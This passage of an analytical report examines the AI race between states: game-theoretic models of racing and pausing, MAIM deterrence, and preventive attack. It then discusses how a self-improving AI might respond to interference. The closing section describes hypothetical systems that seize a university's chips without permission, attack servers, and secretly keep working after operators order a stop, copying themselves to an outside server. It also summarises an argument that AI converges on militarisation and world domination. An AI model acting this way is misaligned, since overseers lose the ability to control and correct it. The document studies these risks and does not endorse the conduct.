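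In the model, halving enmity reduces the risk in every row of the table, and diplomats can at least work on reducing enmity. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the first row from 25% to 70%, which is an argument for merging a country's laboratories.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that came out of RAND in the 1950s (RAND, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds this structure in the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will".

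Whether the race has this structure depends on how states rank four outcomes. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state that is choosing. The first two rows come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the third illustrates a trust dilemma.

| | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | Its rival races alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
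| Trust dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to a joint race because it is so dangerous, and to racing alone because it may not bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

The paper's numbers only just support this. In the revised row, racing and pausing are worth the same if the rival pauses, and racing is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. The paper says that only the ranking matters, but this tie is part of the ranking. Its case therefore depends on a further argument, that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of pausing if the state pauses, but only a 50%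 chance if the state races. Pausing is then worth 2.4 on average and racing is worth 2.

Katzke and Futerman go further and claim that ASI is a trust dilemma, in which states would rather pause together than race alone, and race only if they expect others to. In the third row, a state should pause if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. They reason that a state that races alone still has to avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of the ASI, and survive the concentration of power at home, and that all three dangers are severe if ASI is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

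The disagreement is over whether a government would rather win alone or have nobody race. Someone who expects to be able to control ASI will probably see a prisoner's dilemma, and someone who doesn't will see a trust dilemma. In both games, a state that is certain its rival will race should race too. But if a joint race were even worse than letting the rival win, as it might be if it probably ended in human extinction, the best response to a racing rival would be to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but don't take a position on it.

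RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Despite the paper's title, the model covers more than one kind of game. If both countries think the benefits of being first exceed the risks of accelerating, they are likely to accelerate. If they think the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A country that holds back alone can still be harmed by its rival's unsafe AGI, which limits how much safety it gains from restraint.

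Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will build AGI and that both countries agree about the benefits and risks. The United States and China probably agree less than the second assumption requires. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, which could give countries more reason to cooperate.

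### When would pausing be in a state's interest?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for self-interested states to pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but the mathematics is simple enough to check.

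A frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. The model has five quantities:

- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, where 0 means that the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so if W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled ASI, which both states suffer whoever builds it.
- σ is the technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the lead decides who wins.
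- s is the chance that the winner's ASI is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where exp is the exponential function. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which raises its chance of winning.

The model then gives four thresholds. The frontrunner should pause in response to a laggard that pauses if C is at least

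W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and in response to a laggard that races if C is at least

sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The laggard's two thresholds are the same, except that P replaces 1 − P. Because P is larger than 1 − P, the laggard must fear catastrophe more before it will stop.

Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds on graphs. The numbers below are worked out here from their formulas, with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1:

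| A state should pause if C is above | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 0.39 | Any cost |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | 4.31 | Any cost |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | 13.42 | 17.79 |

With these settings, a C of 1 means that a catastrophe is as much worse than defeat as victory is better than defeat. Someone who would prefer a catastrophe to defeat has a C below zero.

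At a lead of 0.1, the outcome depends on how much both states fear a catastrophe:

- **C = 1:** both race. The frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever happens, so the frontrunner races too. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.
- **C = 3:** either joint racing or joint pausing is stable. Each state should do what it expects the other to do. This is the world of Trust.
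- **C = 5:** both pause. The frontrunner now pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause as well. This is Safe Harmony.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when the frontrunner is further ahead. At a lead of 0.3 and a C of 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The laggard would have about a 5% chance of winning if both paused, and racing alone raises this to 18%. If it won, its ASI would have a 15% chance of being unsafe, but the laggard expects to get nothing from defeat, so it has little to lose. Racing roughly doubles its expected payoff, from 0.05 to 0.10. The laggard stops racing only when C is above about 3.9.

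In the model, states are more willing to pause when the prize for winning, W, is smaller. At a lead of 0.1 and a W of 1, both states are certain to pause only if C is above 4.3. If W were 0.5, because the loser kept its nuclear deterrent and some share of the benefits, a C of about 1.7 would be enough. Whether states would stop therefore depends partly on whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect, since doubling σ lowers the threshold from 4.3 to about 1.4.

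### Problems with the model

This model's most serious problem is how it defines a pause. If both states pause, one of them still builds ASI and wins, but slowly and with no risk. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so a frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 can pause and still win 95% of the time.

A real moratorium, in which nobody built ASI, would require the frontrunner to give up a nearly certain victory and would save the laggard from a nearly certain defeat. The laggard would probably be more willing to accept it than the model suggests, and the frontrunner less willing. States would also be more tempted to cheat, because a cheater would be racing against a rival that had stopped completely.

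The model also exaggerates how much a laggard can gain by cutting safety, at least when it is far behind. In the model, racing nearly quadruples the laggard's chance of winning at a lead of 0.3, but in the previous section's example, a state that was a year behind and skipped all of its safety tests needed another five years to catch up. Nobody has worked out how many months of lead correspond to 0.1 or 0.3, so the model can't be used to tell which case applies to the United States and China.

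The 15% risk from racing is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, while typical estimates for human extinction were around 5%. These are opinions about AI in general, not about the difference in risk between a state that races and one that doesn't. At a 15% risk, a laggard that is 0.1 behind would join a pause only if C was above 2.8. That threshold would rise to 4.8 if the risk were 5%, and fall to 1.3 if it were 30%.

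Finally, Roussel and colleagues assume that the states decide only once. Real governments would decide repeatedly and could respond to each other's choices. That makes cooperation easier in the early years, because a state that cheats can expect its rival to stop cooperating. The advantage fades near the end of the race, when a government may think its next decision is the last one that matters. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends with the first ASI. In practice, the loser might still build its own, which would be another chance for something to go wrong.

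### Misjudging the gap

Both states in these models usually know how far apart they are, but real states can misjudge the gap. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and that the United States was ahead.

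AI capability is harder to measure than the size of a missile arsenal, as the widely varying estimates of China's lag show. Rendall and colleagues add that two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was winning.

Underestimating a lead in AI could be dangerous. In the model, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 and a C of 2 should pause. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.1, racing looks like the better choice, because the laggard is racing and the threshold for pausing is now 4.31. This mistake raises the chance of catastrophe from under 3% to 15%.

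Governments could also misjudge the prize. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the 2025 collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, but his argument will only calm governments that believe it. (Those that don't might consider a preventive attack, as well as racing.)

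### Who benefits from talk of a race?

Governments often hear how close the race is from people with a stake in the answer. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about competition with China comes from the technology industry. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had special access to information and stood to gain from a more competitive policy. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of China's race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

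Companies can use this story to oppose specific rules. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, the think tank's evidence was that Alibaba's Wu Yongming had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. However, the roadmap was the company's and not the Chinese government's.

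A company's warning can be true even if it serves the company's interests, and Alibaba's plans are real. Companies also don't consistently push for a race. Several American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China. The US government has loosened its controls on some of those chips, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it isn't consistently racing either. But companies would naturally like both fewer rules at home and more customers abroad, and the threat from China only helps them argue for fewer rules.

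Politicians have their own reasons to prefer racing. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, so a policy good for the country in the long run may be bad for the party in power. Voters would blame a president who slowed down AI research if China then announced a better model, but they wouldn't know if the slowdown had prevented a catastrophe. Chinese leaders don't face elections, but officials and research institutes there can presumably also get more money by pointing to a foreign rival.

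### Leaders who don't believe in the danger

All of these models assume that governments account for the possibility of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A leader who does this can still want to win an AI race, because AI that is merely very good at coding, cyberattacks or running factories would be worth having. That leader sees most of the benefits of racing and none of the risk, so C doesn't affect their decision, however large it is.

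Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think fear of losing control is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

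This is good evidence that researchers and the public are worried, but much weaker evidence about the few people who would make the decision. Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, has emphasised the risk of not being first. The *Qiushi* article doesn't show that Xi Jinping would make sacrifices to avoid an intelligence explosion.

For a joint pause to hold, both governments would have to be worried enough, and the laggard's beliefs may matter more. Suppose the lead is 0.1, the frontrunner's leaders put C at 3, and the laggard's leaders put it at 1. The laggard will race whatever the frontrunner does, so the frontrunner will race too. If the estimates are swapped, a joint pause is stable, because a frontrunner that can expect to win anyway will wait at a much lower level of worry than a laggard would.

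## How could rivals interfere, and would the threat deter?

A government that can't persuade its rival to pause can still try to stop it, by anything from refusing to sell it chips to bombing its data centres. If the rival expects this, it may decide not to start a programme at all. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on this deterrence, but critics doubt that it would work.

### From export controls to missile strikes

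| Form of interference | What it could achieve | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Slower growth in the rival's computing power | Trade retaliation, and a rival that learns to make its own chips |
| Espionage | Knowledge of how far the rival has got, and perhaps a copy of its models | Exposure, and a suspicion that the spies want to win the race, not just watch it |
| Covert sabotage | A delay or a worse model, without an open confrontation | Hidden faults in an AI system that people go on to use |
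| Open cyberattack | A data centre or its power supply out of action for a time | Retaliation in kind, and harm to others who depend on the same systems |
| Strikes on data centres | The loss of buildings and chips that take months or years to replace | War, possibly nuclear war |

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange most of these on an escalation ladder. Spying on a developer's communications is the lowest rung, while stealing its model counts as covert sabotage. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI, rank above strikes on data centres. They leave export controls off the ladder and discuss them mainly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

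Export controls work slowly. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity delayed catching up by little more than a month. A complete cut-off would do more. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to MAIM's critics, claims that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But much of that supply comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

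The usual precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. An AI project might be even easier to sabotage unnoticed, because training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons. For the same reason, the attacker may never learn whether the sabotage worked. The developer might also use the faulty model to help develop its successor, with results that neither side intended.

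Open cyberattacks may achieve less than many people expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very damaging ones have been rare even in wars involving the countries best at them.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that commercial data centres can become targets, but it's weak evidence that anyone would bomb one in the United States or China, because those countries have nuclear weapons and the UAE and Bahrain don't. Hendrycks and colleagues consider bombing data centres a last resort and probably unnecessary.

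### The argument for MAIM

The case for MAIM has five steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons so much faster than its rivals that it could dominate them.
2. If that state lost control of its superintelligence, every other state would be in danger too.
3. Rivals would therefore face a threat to their survival whether the project succeeded or went wrong, and they couldn't rely on promises of peaceful use.
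4. They could disable the project fairly easily, because its data centres are large and exposed and its computer security is weak.
5. So they would disable it before it finished, and a state that understood this would have little reason to start.

The second step gives even a country's allies a reason to object to its project. On the fourth step, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

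MAIM is partly a prediction that states will be ready to sabotage each other's projects, whether or not anyone approves, and partly a set of proposals meant to stop this from turning into a war. States would build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, agree not to fortify their projects, and make clear in advance how they would escalate. The precedent for agreeing not to fortify is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

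Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat to focus on fully automated AI research because they think it is the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming and for people to lose control. They consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if such research ran at full speed with today's safeguards, and nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. Focusing on one activity would also give states a reason to leave ordinary AI services alone.

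The threat of attack could deter a state only if the state knew what would provoke an attack, its rival could detect the forbidden work in time, the attack would probably succeed, and the state would be better off holding back than going ahead.

### A line that both sides can see

The leading companies' research is already somewhere between AI-assisted and the fully autonomous kind that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter. If AI leads 26% of a company's research one year and 60% the next, a rival has no clear point at which to act. A government could also have an official approve every training run, then claim that its research wasn't fully autonomous.

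RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates their criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he says there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would clearly justify disruption. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Governments could clarify a vague line through regular talks.

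A vague threshold is less of a problem for the power grid, because everyone would notice if it went down. Automated research happens inside a building, where outsiders can't easily see it, and its degree of autonomy is a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but "fully autonomous" is only somewhat less vague.

A rival would also have to announce the threat. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects. Jacob Stokes, an American analyst, has proposed that Washington consider strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, but his proposal is not an official threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people don't yet see building ASI as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as security officials learn what is at stake.

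### Enough warning

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that detection is MAIM's critical weakness. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply with Khoja.) Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but those counts don't capture progress from better algorithms. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials who had presumably been watching China's chips closely.

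Arnold worries that the United States could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was about to build superintelligence, or it might miss a new architecture that put China ahead. Watching at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, would also strain the resources of an intelligence service.

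False alarms could be common even if the spies were good. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has started a fully automated research programme. Suppose also that an intelligence service would detect such a programme 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if there wasn't one. Then only about a third of its alarms would be correct. These numbers are invented, but most warnings can be wrong whenever the thing to be detected is rare.

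The United States and China also face different obstacles to detecting and stopping each other's projects. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that American security is too weak to keep China from following technical work inside US projects. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although their open models reveal a good deal. But IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might correctly identify an American self-improvement programme and see no reason to stop it.

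David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, raised the problem of speed in *Refining MAIM* (2025). As Hendrycks and Khoja describe his argument, the whole process might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

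In the earlier example with r at 1.2, ten doublings of efficiency took about three years, which would give a rival time to investigate, argue and act. If the first doubling took six days instead of six months, all ten would take less than six weeks. The need to train and test each new model makes the slower case more likely, at least at the start. However, a government might need months to be sure of what it was seeing, and that could take up much of the warning time.

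Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to ASI, with or without MAIM. That's true, and their proposed inspections could help. But Arnold's point still holds, because deterrence fails if states can't tell when to carry out the threat, even if MAIM didn't cause the poor visibility.

### An attack that works

Mazarr doesn't find the basic threat credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the most important facilities are few and large, and that there are many ways to disrupt them without missiles.

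They may be thinking of different targets. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of closely coordinated computing power, which favours a few very large sites, but copies of an AI researcher can run in many data centres at once. Destroying the largest site might delay the next big training run while most of the research continued. It also wouldn't erase what the project had already learned, and a model can survive as a file stored elsewhere.

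For similar reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers would get better at spreading training across sites, until they no longer needed giant data centres to go beyond today's frontier. Still, a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

They are more worried that cyberattacks could stop working. A well-funded project could use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its software, and the state could guard the project's sites far better than companies do now. If covert sabotage became impossible, only missiles would be left, so better defences would make MAIM depend more on the threat that governments are least likely to carry out and would most regret.

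Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made another criticism in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, they argued that MAIM lacks two strengths of nuclear deterrence: reliable retaliation and clear knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because it threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. A state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, even if it will never know who sabotaged it.

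This is a good answer for the final attack but a problem for the early steps on the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want mild sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line. A developer that blames a software fault for its failed training run won't receive the warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country.

### A reason to hold back

Even the threat of a reliable attack may not deter a state. Rehman and colleagues argue, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Abecassis similarly doubts that the harm from an attack would deter a determined state.

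A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let V be the value of a successful project, p the chance that rivals stop it, D any further damage they do, and B the value of holding back. Racing is the better choice if

(1 − p)V − pD > B

Suppose that V is 1 and p is 0.8. If an attack only ends the project and holding back brings nothing, D and B are both 0. Racing is then worth 0.2, which is more than holding back, so even an 80% chance of losing the project does not deter a state. The threat would deter if D rose above 0.25, perhaps because the attacker also threatens other targets, or if B rose above 0.2, with the other value still at 0.

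Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if a state went ahead. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might choose a slower and safer method to avoid provoking an attack. In the example, if the project and its defences cost 0.1, racing would be worth only 0.1. They also doubt that a state would continue no matter what once it expected escalating sabotage.

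Their reply works better for a state with a lot to lose and a decent alternative. B depends mostly on what the other side does. If a state holds back while its rival continues, it may have given up the race for nothing, and B is negative. The United States would be unlikely to deter a Chinese project by threatening it while rushing ahead with its own. The threat is more likely to work if the state making it also shows that it is holding back, which is harder than preparing a cyberattack.

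Each government also has to believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a warning from nuclear security, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. A leader who thinks of an AI programme as industrial policy won't expect a rival to respond to it with missiles.

### When do states attack first?

A preventive attack is one a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when the pursuit of AGI might lead to one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the paper's main variables: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well prevention would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

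Israel's preventive attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 worked, at least at first. Israel believed the reactor was part of a secret weapons programme and wanted to strike before it began operating, because a later attack could have caused a meltdown. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* considers the operation successful by Israel's own justification. But Iraq later began a larger and more secret weapons programme, and some historians think the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb.

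The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. In 1963, the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but Moscow wasn't interested. President Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. American officials had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks.

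Applied to these cases and to a large AI project in either superpower, the four variables look roughly like this:

| | Osirak, 1981 | China, 1964 | A US or Chinese AI project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected shift in power | Very large, in Israel's view | Limited, in Washington's view | Anywhere from modest to decisive |
| Chance of success | High against a single reactor | Good for a delay, poor for a permanent end | Doubtful if the work is spread out |
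| Cost | Low, since Iraq was already at war with Iran | A possible war with China | A possible nuclear war |
| Expected conflict | High | Uncertain | Uncertain |

An AI project looks more like the Chinese case, except that the shift in power could be much larger. That fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless activity in a nuclear-armed country. But they add that both might accept the risk of war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

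Whether a rival attacks could therefore depend on what its leaders believe about AGI. According to Clark, the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. He calls this a trap for people who advise governments, since telling leaders how powerful AI could become might also give them a reason to attack. A leader who dismisses superintelligence may race carelessly but has little reason to attack a rival over it.

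RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI could do might make leaders more eager to act early, but also reluctant to risk a war over a danger they can't measure.

The later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the judgement that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the usual picture of MAIM, by contrast, a worried laggard sabotages the leader. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and it may have new weapons to attack with. A laggard that automates its research to catch up might therefore be in most danger after the leader has built AGI.

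### Secrecy and haste

Automated AI research would be harder to deter than a nuclear weapons programme because it would be harder to detect. A state that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and inspectors have spent decades learning how to track both. Automated AI research runs on the same kind of chips as commercial chatbots, so a government could switch a data centre from one to the other without changing anything visible to a satellite.

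The threat of attack would give a state reasons to hide its progress. Arnold expects states to combine secrecy with counterespionage and disinformation that makes their progress look slower than it is. This would be sensible for each state, but it would weaken deterrence, which depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. More spying might not help, because the target can't easily tell whether a foreign agent wants to monitor its project or copy it.

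The threat of attack can also give a government a reason to hurry. If a project has a 5% chance of being destroyed in any month, it has about a 29% chance of surviving for 24 months and a 54% chance of surviving for 12. A government could nearly double its chance of finishing by halving the time it took, perhaps by cutting safety tests. This assumes that going faster doesn't make the project easier to notice. If a sudden concentration of chips and researchers raised the monthly risk to 10%, the 12-month project would have only a 28% chance of surviving, about the same as the 24-month project at the lower risk.

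Each side might also strike early because it expects the other to. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state that thinks it is close to superintelligence expects an attack and so decides to attack first.

A state could instead make its projects harder to destroy. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and protected data centres with spare capacity, to make an attack less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient, whoever gets to AGI first.

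This is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. Hendrycks and colleagues want dangerous projects to stay vulnerable, and they worry that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. Resilience is the better policy if the greater danger is an attack based on a false alarm. But if a state really is about to lose control of a superintelligence, its rivals may want to be able to attack the data centre. Fortification would protect the project in both cases, and a rival would have trouble telling from outside which case it was in.

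## Why might a self-improving AI treat interference as an obstacle?

When a rival attacks an AI project, the government behind it can repair the damage, hide the work or hit back. The AI systems doing the research might also respond, with or without instructions. A system that plans ahead only has to work out that the attack makes its task harder and that it can do something about it, so it could respond without hating the attackers or fearing being switched off.

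### Instrumental goals

*Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI avoids trucks because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. Keeping the robot intact is an instrumental goal, and the AI has it even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

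In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help them achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations. He lists five, both there and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" for these goals because people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals,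 not because they have a drive to file them.

Bostrom also describes exceptions to the thesis. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources needed to gain it, but it is extremely valuable to an agent that has nearly unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence.

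### When the task is to improve AI

In a state programme for automated research, the AI system's task is to make AI more capable, whereas for most AI systems this would at best be a means to something else. Its need for resources is therefore more direct. It needs computing power for its experiments, time to finish them, and continued operation. Sabotage can remove all three. A cyberattack that shuts down a data centre for a month takes away the chips and a month of research time, and stops the AI researchers running there.

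A self-improving AI succeeds by building the model that will replace it, so it has more reason to protect its chips, research records and successor than to protect itself. If its goals also extend to what the successor will do, it has a reason to protect the successor's goals. A rival who tampered with the training data would then threaten those goals as well as the successor's benchmark scores.

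### The militarisation argument

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, make a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will tend to become military AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. An AI system has goals without limits in space or time, or goals that cover the whole Earth.
2. Such goals conflict with those of people, states and other AI systems that exist or might exist later.
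3. The main way to stop all these rivals is to gain power over them, so the system has a reason to seek world domination.
4. That requires ways to kill opponents or change their will without negotiating. Turchin and Denkenberger call the creation of these tools, and of the strategies that go with them, militarisation.
5. A system that doesn't militarise loses to one that does. Even a system with quite different goals must therefore adopt military ones, at least until it has won.

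They think this applies to benevolent AI too, since it would need to reach everyone on Earth to protect them from other AIs. An AI's possible enemies include its owners, nation states, other AI teams, other AIs, and hypothetical opponents such as aliens. Stopping other teams would probably be more urgent than disarming states. The AI might stop those teams by erasing hard drives or inserting errors into code, the kind of sabotage that governments are expected to use under MAIM.

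Turchin and Denkenberger also explain why a military project might get there first. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape its owners and rebuild itself at the same time. Escape favours a small, agile program that watches the outside world, while self-improvement takes a large program and long periods of attention to its own workings. An AI that cooperated with its owners would avoid this conflict, and people could help if it got stuck. The owners most interested in using it to gain power over others would probably be military. (The AI could still turn on them after they had won.)

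The argument depends heavily on its first step, because a system with limited goals has no reason to dominate the world. The third step is also weak. Unlimited goals give a system a reason to want power, but trying to seize it could be a bad plan if the system would lose everything by failing. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a formal model in which rational agents trade as long as trade benefits them more than force. The fifth step overstates the effect of competition, since many weakly armed countries survive alongside strong ones.

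The point about cooperation is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the AI rebelling. A state and its AI system could both want to defeat the rival.

### Orders, tasks and disobedience

An AI system could act against a rival on its government's orders, because its task seems to require it, or against its operators' wishes. These cases have different causes, which the argument from instrumental goals tends to obscure.

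Suppose a state's AI system must raise the next model's benchmark score from 60 to 70 by 31 March. On 1 March, it has an 80% chance of succeeding. A foreign cyberattack then takes half of its chips offline, and the chance falls to 40%.

**The state orders it to act.** An official tells the system to expel the intruders and disable the servers they are using, and it does. The system only has to obey, and doesn't need any interest in its own survival. As with other weapons, the official may have blamed the wrong country, or the rival may escalate.

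**The task implies it.** Nobody mentions the attack, and the system's instructions contain only the target and the date. The system compares four plans:

| Plan | Chance of reaching the target |
| --- | --- |
| Run fewer, better-chosen experiments | 45% |
| Ask its operators for spare chips and wait | 60% |
| Take over idle chips at a university without asking | 70% |
| Disable the attackers' servers and recover its own | 75% |

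If only the target counts, the system attacks the servers. It would stop if its operators told it to, and it isn't rebelling. Its operators gave it a goal without specifying which methods were unacceptable. A system that understood those limits would ask for chips and settle for 60%.

**It acts against its operators' wishes.** The government fears a war, so it tells the system to stop retaliating and accept missing the deadline. The system secretly carries on and copies itself to an outside server. It now treats its operators' decision as an obstacle, like the missing chips.

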